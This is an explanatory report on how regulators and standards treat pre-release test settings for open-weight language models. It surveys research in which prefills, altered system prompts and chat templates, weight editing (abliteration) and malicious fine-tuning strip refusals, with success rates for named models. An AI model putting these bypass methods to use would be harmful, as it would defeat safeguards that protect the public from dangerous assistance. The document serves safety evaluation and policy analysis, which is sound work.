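# What standards and regulatory guidance say about test configurations for open-weight models before release

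## What is a test configuration, and why does releasing weights make it a matter for regulators?

A large language model consists of a large set of numbers, its trained parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others, including DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and OpenAI in the United States, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

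Developers commonly test a model before release for dangerous abilities and for how readily it helps with harmful requests. The results depend on the test's settings as well as on the model's weights. A test configuration is everything the tester sets other than the weights: the instructions the model gets in advance, the format of the conversation, any text already placed in the answer, the sampling settings (which control how random the choice of each word is), the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets. The developer default is the configuration the developer ships or recommends.

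Governments have begun to write rules and guidance on testing before release. Someone who downloads a model can change any of these settings, so it matters whether governments ask developers to test under changed settings as well as the default ones.

### What the model reads

*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, explains that every language model continues a single sequence of tokens, whether or not it was trained for chat. Tokens are the word fragments in which the model processes text. The chat template is the format that turns the messages a user sees into this sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each speaker begins and ends.

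One of the guide's examples uses a small chat model, Zephyr-7B. The system prompt, meaning the instructions that come before the user's first message, tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The model receives the system prompt and the question, in that order, as one string. Each has a marker before it that shows whose turn it is and an end marker after it. The string finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model's answer starts there. Zephyr's answer begins with "Matey" and explains, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food.

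Hugging Face warns that if the final marker is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The model replies because its training has made a reply likely after that marker, which is why small edits to the string can matter so much. Discussions of open-weight models often mention four edits.

| Change | What differs in the string | In the helicopter example |
|---|---|---|
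| New system prompt | The words inside the system turn | Another instruction, or none, replaces the pirate |
| Altered chat template | The markers, their order or their presence | The same words stand between another model's markers |
| Prefill | Text follows the marker that opens the answer | The answer already starts with "Exactly three, provided", and the model carries on |
| Raw completion | The whole template disappears | The model gets the bare question as plain text to continue |

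Each row leaves some choices open. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct are built on the same base model but use different markers, so "the wrong template" can mean many things. OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has both a system message and a developer message, and the company's example puts the instruction to talk like a pirate in the developer message. A tester told to "change the system prompt" would have to ask which message to change.

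Programmers can use prefill to get structured data by writing the first characters and letting the model fill in the rest. Users can also use it to skip the opening words in which a model would normally decline. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, "prefill" can refer to two different tests. One puts the text in the answer, which closes the reasoning before the model has written any. The other puts the text in the reasoning and leaves it open, so the model continues that line of thought.

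Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* contrasts a standard language model, which continues a single string of text, with a chat model, which continues a series of messages that each carry a role. Raw completion runs a chat model the older way, as if it were a standard language model. Developers teach refusals largely through conversations in the chat format, and evaluators need to test each model to learn how well its refusals hold outside that format.

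None of these changes takes special skill. For lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, *Chat Templates* documents one command-line option that applies the template, another that inserts a system prompt, and a setting for a prefix to the answer. Leaving all three at their defaults is also a choice of configuration.

Retraining alters the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model rather than a new configuration of the old one. Retraining and changing the configuration still belong together for a regulator, because downloading the weights makes both possible.

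### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The operator of a hosted service assembles the string on its own machines, where its software adds the markers to customers' messages. Many operators let customers write the system prompt, but they can still put their own instructions ahead of the customer's or reject any request that arrives with a half-written answer. They can also run filters, separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes how Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model comes with no such filters, and nobody can revoke access to it.

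Tests before release are the last ones whose results the developer of an open-weight model can fully act on. Suppose that, a month after release, a model is found to give dangerous help whenever its answer starts with a certain phrase. The operator of a hosted service can stop all customers from starting the answer with that phrase the same afternoon. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies will still work. Hall (2026) makes the same point about national policy in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, arguing that the spread of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that the developer controls.

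A test under the developer's default settings is therefore less informative for downloaded weights than for a hosted service. The operator of a hosted service can enforce the defaults, so the test reflects how people will actually use the model, whereas users who download the weights can ignore them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that HarmBench, a well-known benchmark of harmful requests, leaves out the filters that surround a deployed system, probably because there are so many possible configurations. This omission makes a hosted product look less safe than it is, because its filters add protection that the benchmark doesn't measure. It doesn't distort the result for an open-weight model, because users get the weights without the filters. However, the result doesn't cover untested settings, and the same paper cites earlier research showing that even small changes to a system prompt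 can compromise safety.

Hosted and open-weight models share some risks and safeguards. Adversarial prompting, often called jailbreaking, means wording a message to get an answer that the model is trained to refuse. It requires only the user's message, so it threatens hosted models as well. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies that add their own controls. But misuse rules are aimed at people set on misuse, who can avoid those companies.

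There are serious reasons to publish weights anyway. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Researchers and businesses also value being able to run a model locally and adapt it. A government that wants to keep those benefits gives up most of its control over a model after release, so it has to rely more on measures taken before release.

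### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether its refusals and other protections hold. A refusal therefore counts in opposite ways in the two tests. A typical result of a safeguard test is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated configuration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, distinguishes the two kinds of test and deals almost entirely with capability tests.

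In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a model 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. The model declines 60 and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. As a test of safeguards, this gives a refusal rate of 60 percent, which is somewhat reassuring. If the tester is measuring capability and marks refusals as wrong, the score is 36 percent, which suggests a mediocre knowledge of chemistry. Yet the model was right on 90 percent of the questions it tried. That figure is not a reliable measure of its ability either, because the declined questions may be harder or easier than the rest, and the tester can only find out by getting the model to attempt them.

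Capability elicitation means bringing out the most that a model can do on a test. It may involve clearer instructions, more attempts or a prompt that draws fewer refusals. The International Network accepts such prompts when the aim is to find the upper limit of an ability. A refusal is the desired result in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it leaves the tester without a measurement of the ability.

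Confusing a capability test with a safeguard test is a serious mistake for an open-weight model. A developer who reports the 36 percent as the model's ability is counting on a protection that any user may be able to remove, and may decide whether to release the model on that basis. A capability test needs the configuration that brings out the best performance, while a safeguard test needs the range of configurations that an adversary would try. An instruction to "evaluate the model before release" doesn't specify the configurations for either test.

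### The official texts and their force

The main binding law here is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces against providers of general-purpose models. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the providers' duties began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over them until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has since been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by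 Pour Demain that found its projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A code of practice details how to comply with a statute. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign still have the Act's duties and must show compliance another way.

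Voluntary guidelines carry no penalty. In the United States they come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and in particular from a centre within it that has changed its name twice. As the US AI Safety Institute, the centre issued the draft on misuse risk that NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes, and took comments until March 2025. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand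 causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order gives the new term the old statutory definition, so both terms refer to the same technology. Most of the centre's work on evaluation so far carries the CAISI name.

Under either name, the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, but it can test open-weight models without one. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 among its 2026 work. NIST also released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and promised more guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A later draft, on how far AI improves what people can do, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Guidelines can gain influence indirectly when buyers start to ask for them, and CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which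 buys for the federal government.

Technical standards are specifications that a standards body agrees on so that different organisations do the same thing in the same way. A testing standard could, for example, fix the exact prefill that every laboratory uses. In a report on how to judge AI standards, NIST lists testing and evaluation methods among the areas that urgently need standards, and describes the American approach as led by the private sector. Standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. European law routinely refers to standards, and a company that follows one the Commission has formally recognised is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

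### Four ways to read a clause

For any test condition, such as a prefill, an official text can stand in one of four relations to it.

- **Named:** the text mentions the condition. "Test the model with text already placed in its answer" would name prefill.
- **Implied:** the text sets a general duty that a developer cannot meet without the condition. A duty to test every input format open to a person who holds the weights would imply prefill without using the word.
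- **Left open:** the text neither asks for the condition nor rules it out. "Evaluate the model with appropriate methods" is the usual form.
- **Excluded:** the text puts the condition out of scope, as the International Network does with refusal testing.

It can be hard to tell whether a text implies a test condition or leaves it open, and people who want more testing will be tempted to treat open conditions as implied. A fair check is whether a developer who skipped the condition could still truthfully claim to have done what the text requires. If so, the text leaves the condition open, even though its general spirit may favour thorough work.

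How precisely a text describes a test is separate from how binding it is. Under a statute, a company can face a fine of 3 percent of turnover for failing to test, yet be free to choose every setting. Developers can ignore a guideline without consequence even if it specifies the system prompt, the template and the number of attempts. Determining what a developer must do before publishing weights therefore requires checking both how specific each clause is and whether it is binding.

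## How much do results change when the configuration changes, and does it matter if users can retrain the model?

Prefills, which are text placed at the start of a model's answer, can move test results across almost the whole scale. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests, but with up to 99.4 percent when the researchers began every answer with the same short prefill (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

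They published this on November 9, 2026, five days after the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the full weights. The Kimi launch post said the company planned to release them by November 4. On that schedule, people already had copies that Moonshot could not correct. The prefill was the same for every request, so Moonshot could have run a test of this kind by adding one setting to its scripts.

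### Which prefill, where, and how many tries

The Kimi result covers one model. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) compares 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Its main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each strategy had five versions for each request, which makes 115 attempts per request. Two automated graders, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, read the request and the answer but not the prefill. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave the answer at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to the harmful purpose and Qwen3Guard also labelled it harmful.

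With the best single strategy, GLM-4.7 answered 74 percent of the requests, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b each answered more than 90 percent. When a request counted as answered if any of the 115 attempts succeeded, the rate was close to 100 percent for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, at 75 percent. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

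Making more attempts inflates such figures by itself. If a model gives a harmful answer on 3 percent of independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 115 tries is 1 − 0.97^115, or about 97 percent. To account for this, Struppek and colleagues also made 115 attempts per request without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83 percent of the requests in that test, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points to its score. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more often in the same test, and the prefills account for most of the increase in their scores.

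The choice of prefill matters just as much. Across the six large models the study compares in detail, the most effective strategy averaged 73.7 percent and a generic one averaged 19.6 percent. A prefill written specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 54.8 percent, 22.4 points above the best general strategy for that model. A developer told only to "test with prefills" could therefore comply by using a weak one and report a reassuring result.

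For reasoning models, the position of the prefill can determine whether it succeeds. When the researchers put text in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded for 25 percent of requests. When they left the reasoning empty and put text in the answer, that figure was at least 99 percent. A test report would therefore need to state where the prefill went.

Several other reasoning models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes, which seems right for downloaded weights, because anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning. A grader who saw only the final answer would record a refusal. In its own tests of extremist requests, the CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses the label "hedged compliance" for a similar case,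 in which an answer opens with a refusal and then supplies the content anyway.

Prefilling can also make a model less capable. Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Almost all the prefills that skipped its reasoning lowered its score by 10 to 54 points, although a prefill tailored to the model lowered it by only 4.8. Most prefills hardly affected the Qwen3-Next models. The configuration that best defeats refusals may therefore be a poor one for measuring capability, which is another reason to run safeguard tests and capability tests separately.

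These rates measure how readily the models answer more than how dangerous the answers are. Most of the requests were for general information rather than help with a difficult technical step, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They inspected some of the grading by hand and found a few errors in both directions.

### System prompts and chat templates

FAR.AI also tested an open-weight model through its developer's own hosted service. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in several high-risk areas. FAR.AI then tried three attacks. The first used only the user's message, succeeded every time and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's effort. The second also used the system prompt and took about 45 minutes to develop. The third used the system prompt and a prefill and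 took about 150 minutes. The second and third attacks each succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. The post gives neither the number of requests nor the grading method.

Exposing the weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not require changing the configuration. The successful user message had circulated on social media as an attack on the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged, so ordinary adversarial prompting under the developer default would have been enough. The test also can't show how much the system prompt contributed, because the attack that used it changed the user's message as well.

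*Mind the GAP* (2026) measures how safely six models use software tools under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stresses safety and one that encourages tool use. Claude's rate of safe tool use ranged from 74 to 95 percent across the prompts, and GPT-5.2's from 16 to 73 percent. For each of the other four models, the highest and lowest rates differed by 29 to 45 percentage points. These figures don't directly show how often open-weight models would comply with harmful requests, because some of the six are hosted models and a model that makes safe tool calls may still write harmful text.

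*PsychoSafe* (2026) found smaller effects when it tested a Qwen3.5 model's chat answers to harmful requests that used various kinds of persuasion. With no system prompt, the model complied with 59.3 percent of requests that used a logical appeal and 49.4 percent of those that misrepresented their purpose. A system prompt about safety, which anyone who downloads the model can delete, reduced these rates to 46.2 and 42.4 percent.

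Testing many system prompts is possible, at least on a small model. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) pairs 100 system prompts with 2,622 attack prompts, making 262,200 combinations. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, partly because it is cheap to query. Changing several settings together saves time but makes the result hard to interpret. For instance, Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 in one configuration with the provider's filter and the model's reasoning on, and in another with less filtering. A difference between the two could come from any of the settings that changed.

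For altered chat templates, the evidence is older and less direct. Jiang and colleagues, in *ChatBug* (2024), identified templates as a weakness shared by chat models, because the models are trained to expect a rigid format that users don't have to follow. More recent work shows that unusual input doesn't always weaken refusals. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports results for five small open-weight models on the same 300 harmful requests, each written in an ordinary form and six unusual forms. Gemma 2 9B complied with 12 percent of the requests in the ordinary form and 0 to 10.3 percent in the unusual forms. Mistral 7B complied with 91 percent in the ordinary form, 98.7 percent in one unusual form, and 82.3 percent in another.

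A template can also affect a model during training. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers retrained a model of 2 billion parameters with and without the chat template. On one benchmark of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time with the template and 29 percent without it. On another benchmark, they succeeded 13 percent of the time with the template and 20 percent without it. These results come from retraining, so they are not good evidence of what happens when someone swaps the template of a finished model. Together, the studies give a regulator good grounds to ask for prefill tests, fair grounds to ask for system prompt tests, and little basis for predicting which template change would be the most damaging.

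Differences in grading add to the uncertainty. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one model to grade answers under 12 versions of the grading instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, and much of the variation came from rewordings meant to be equivalent. Such differences are far too small to explain a jump from 0.3 to 99.4 percent, but they could easily produce a ten-point gap between two laboratories' results.

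### Defences against retraining and the cheaper ways around them

The configuration changes described so far don't alter the published weights. Researchers who want refusals to last in open-weight models have worried more about fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Two defences are TAR, which trains a model against simulated retraining attacks so that it keeps refusing, and SEAM, which causes harmful retraining to damage the model's general abilities.

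*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes tests of open-weight model defences against attacks that involve no retraining. The attacks raised harmful compliance from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) appears to be a longer account of the same work. It breaks the results down by attack and gives a top figure of 96 percent.

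The two attacks were a single generic prefill and abliteration, which edits the weights directly to weaken refusals and needs far less computing than retraining. The researchers used harmful requests from three public benchmarks, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench, and a grading model classified each exchange as harmful or not. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent of requests.

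| Version of the model | No attack | Prefill | Edited weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 5–13 | 10–20 | 85–97 | 86–99 |
| SEAM | 0–2 | 6–10 | 73–96 | 73–88 |
| TAR | 4–29 | 9–27 | 26–62 | 28–43 |

The high rates come from editing the weights. The prefill had a modest effect, in line with the weak results for generic prefills in FAR.AI's larger study. This paper is therefore poor evidence that prefilling alone defeats these defences. The figures for edited weights favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 different edits for each request and counted a success if any worked. However, ten edits chosen in advance on other requests achieved 85 percent of the full effect on average.

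The results for TAR are less certain. On HarmBench it complied with 29 percent of requests before any attack, which doesn't fit the summary figure of under 10 percent. The paper also gives two rates, 33 and 77 percent, for what it presents as the same full search on that benchmark. Neither problem affects the finding for SEAM, which almost never complied under normal conditions but whose safeguards failed on most requests once the researchers edited the weights.

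A defence that resists a resource-intensive attack can therefore still fail against one that needs far fewer resources. A developer who tested SEAM only against retraining could greatly overestimate its robustness. Kuo and colleagues also used their results to improve the defences. Adding simulated weight edits to the training lowered the success rates of editing, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20 percent.

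### The retraining objection

One argument against this testing is that if anyone can retrain an open-weight model until it never refuses, it hardly matters whether its refusals survive a prefill or a new template. On this view, the people regulators worry about most will retrain the model, so developers should assume that refusals are gone and spend their effort on finding out what the model can do without them.

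There is strong evidence that retraining can weaken a model's safety behavior. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that training on 1,000 harmless examples cut models' safety scores by more than 60 percent on average. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make both an open-weight DeepSeek model and hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the operator of a hosted model can screen the training data or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

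Editing the weights also reduces refusals in large models, though less completely. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports results for a 320-billion-parameter model on seven sets of harmful requests. Before the edit, the model refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests in six sets and 51 percent in the seventh, which included many questions that were merely sensitive. After the edit, it refused 8 to 48 percent in all seven. Of the 799 requests with usable results both before and after the edit, 546 changed from a refusal to something else, nearly always a compliant answer, and two changed to a refusal.

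### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it ran the sort of test that the objection calls for. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how the company applied this principle to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused requests, although determined attackers would not use that version.

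They used malicious fine-tuning, which meant retraining the model as an attacker would and then measuring its abilities. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a good training system, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training on an existing model but could not build a comparable one from scratch.

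The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The researchers then tried to improve its abilities in two areas.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including some that asked it to find errors deliberately inserted into laboratory protocols. Refusals can hide considerable ability. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, but after retraining it scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. It remained below human experts at finding faults in protocols.

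For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The model's score on that test rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where it had to chain together the steps of an attack, it never succeeded without hints. Refusals did not affect these results, because the released model had never declined a cybersecurity task. It failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches.

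OpenAI compared these scores with those of other models to judge whether to release the weights. Its internal framework sets a threshold called High, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's hosted model o3 was below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology comparison. Retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than this version on one internal biology test and lower on the others. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity it matched or trailed o3 throughout. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area, and the company released the weights.

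Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model, gpt-oss, but not the other open-weight models they compared it with, so the comparison probably overstates its advance over them. They may also have underestimated its absolute ability, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of small improvements could take open-weight models past a dangerous level without any one release seeming important.

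The conclusion about gpt-oss also depended on the model's dangerous capabilities being fairly weak. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since. According to the Kimi launch post, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent. As open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, fewer developers will be able to assume that refusals are gone and still find the model safe to publish.

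### What configuration tests add

The usual reply to the retraining objection is that many would-be misusers lack the skill, data and money to retrain a model. This is more convincing for some kinds of retraining than for others. OpenAI's imagined attacker needed a budget in the millions to increase the model's abilities. But removing refusals can take as few as 1,000 examples, and one person can then share the modified model with everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that uncensored versions of many open models were already public in 2025. FAR.AI's researchers used one, a modified Gemma 3 model, to write most of their prefills, so they didn't have to remove a model's refusals themselves.

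Removing refusals is not becoming reliably harder either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and answers its title question with "Not Uniformly". For the largest models, however, the CTC Sentinel considers the process uncertain and often damaging to performance. Someone who wants the full ability of a very large new model may therefore have to wait for a good uncensored version or use a worse one, whereas a prefill works on the day of release.

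For some models, prefilling may give better answers than editing the weights. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled models with versions whose weights others had edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged the answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It picked the prefilled model's answers in 86.9 percent of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited versions' answers in 85.8 and 92.2 percent for the two Qwen3-Next models. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it may favour prefilling, since they made 115 prefilled attempts per request and ran the edited models only five times. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that changing the weights is always the stronger attack and makes the others irrelevant.

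Configuration also matters for people who use the original weights through someone else's service. They can't retrain the model, but they may well control its configuration. FAR.AI carried out all its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface, which let the testers set the system prompt and write the start of the model's answer (prefilling). Several other providers also support prefilling. Many businesses presumably build products on unmodified weights too, although it is hard to say how many. They need to know whether the refusals hold under their own system prompt, and a test that assumes all refusals are gone doesn't measure this.

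If a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it refuses dangerous requests, it can't dismiss a failed prefill test on the ground that attackers could have retrained the model anyway. That would concede that the refusals were never much protection. The EU's Code of Practice likewise ties safeguard tests to a developer's reliance on safeguards. If the developer argues only that the model lacks dangerous abilities, the retraining objection to prefill tests is largely right about the most serious harms.

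### When each test is informative

If a model might have dangerous abilities, the developer should first test its capabilities without refusals. In areas where an attacker could plausibly add to those abilities, the developer should also retrain the model to strengthen them. If the model still performs well below the level that would worry the developer, a prefill can expose little dangerous ability, and a poor safeguard result shouldn't block release on grounds of catastrophic risk. That safeguard result could still matter for fraud, harassment and other harms that require no exceptional ability.

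If the capability result is high, the developer has to say what will stop people from using the ability. Tests under changed system prompts, templates and prefills then show how little effort it takes to get past the model's refusals. A failure is more informative than a pass. If one fixed prefill works on 99 percent of requests, the refusals are easy to bypass, but a model that passes with that prefill may fail with another, as the results for Qwen3-Next Thinking suggest. Even a long run of passes could support only the claim that the refusals deter casual misuse, not that they will stop a capable attacker, who could retrain the model to remove them.

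Testing whether retraining removes a model's refusals is useful mainly to a developer that claims its safeguards resist tampering. Given the SEAM results, such a developer should also test the safeguards against prefills and direct edits to the weights.

In July 2026 NIST reported that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 allowed help with developing software exploits. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. That is a claim about ability, and FAR.AI's 99.4 percent doesn't refute it, because a model can agree to help with an attack and be bad at it. But removing data doesn't prove the claim either. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss and found no clear loss of biological ability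 compared with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. To check Moonshot's claim, a tester would have to get past the refusals, retrain the model on hacking tasks and measure how much of the ability comes back.

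## What does NIST's misuse-risk guidance ask of a developer who will release weights?

NIST AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on how developers can prevent misuse of powerful models, recommends that developers adapt a model to find out how much it can do and let testers attack its safeguards with as much access as a real attacker would have. A developer who followed this in good faith before publishing weights would test well beyond the developer default. However, the guidance is voluntary and, as far as NIST's own pages show, still a draft. It also doesn't mention prefills, chat templates or system prompts.

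### The status of the draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) in July 2024. Comments were due by September 9, according to *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. More than 70 experts commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released a much longer second public draft (2025) on January 15, 2025, with new appendices on measuring misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

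Both drafts cite Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. NIST continued the work at first, updating its announcement on February 4 and inviting comments until March 15. The 2025 draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that the revocation left in place.

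It is unclear what NIST did with the draft after March 2025. NIST's guidelines page lists the second draft, but the page dates from January 2025. A March 2026 note in Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the project as active as of August 14, 2025, but this is weak evidence because the same note describes the March 2025 comment deadline in the present tense. The uncertainty matters less to a developer than it might seem, because a final version would settle the wording but still be voluntary.

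### Which models the guidance covers

The guidance applies to "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The definition therefore covers an open-weight model that lacks a dangerous ability when published but would gain it with a little retraining.

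Safeguards against unsafe use, such as refusals, don't take a model outside the definition. But the size condition excludes many of the small models that researchers use to study configurations, such as Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2025 draft puts more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore argue that its release needs little testing because equally capable weights are already public, perhaps with the refusals removed. This may well be right for any single release, but Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned against relying on the argument because small increases in risk add up across releases.

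The institute sets out seven objectives, from forecasting a model's abilities to publishing reports about them. Each objective has numbered practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of documents that would show what the developer did. Practices 4.1 and 4.2 cover capability tests and safeguard tests, and the practices under Objective 5 cover the decision to release.

### Capability tests with the model at its best

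In Practice 4.1, NIST tells evaluators to maximise the model's performance on each task. It suggests adjusting the prompts, fine-tuning the model and improving the scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and try again. Testing only the default configuration would not meet this guidance unless that configuration already produced the model's best performance. Counting refusals as wrong answers and reporting the result as the model's ability would not meet it either. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is close to what NIST recommends.

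Developers could follow this recommendation without trying a prefill. The institute's list of methods ends with "other means", which could include prefills. But prefills can also lower a model's scores, so a developer looking for the highest score would often do better to retrain the model.

The institute also asks evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's. Suppose a team spends two weeks on prompts and tools, and the model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks. People who download the weights may spend years on them and share what they learn, so the developer should assume that the model could eventually solve more than 40. The cyber appendix suggests using evidence to estimate the likely gain, and choosing a larger estimate if the model differs so much from earlier ones that existing scaffolding may not suit it. The appendix offers no formula, so two developers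 with the same score could make very different allowances and both claim to have followed the recommendation. The institute acknowledges that evaluators still need better methods.

Most of the practical advice on elicitation is in the same appendix. It suggests that evaluators try out prompts and scaffolding on a "development set" of similar tasks and keep the real test tasks separate, to avoid tuning the model to the test questions. They can also read transcripts to see why the model failed, install the tools a human expert would use, and tell the model about them in its initial prompt. For tasks where success is easy to check, such as finding a software flaw, they can run many attempts and keep the best. These suggestions describe a test configuration in more detail than anything in the main text, but they concern what a model can do with help, not whether it refuses.

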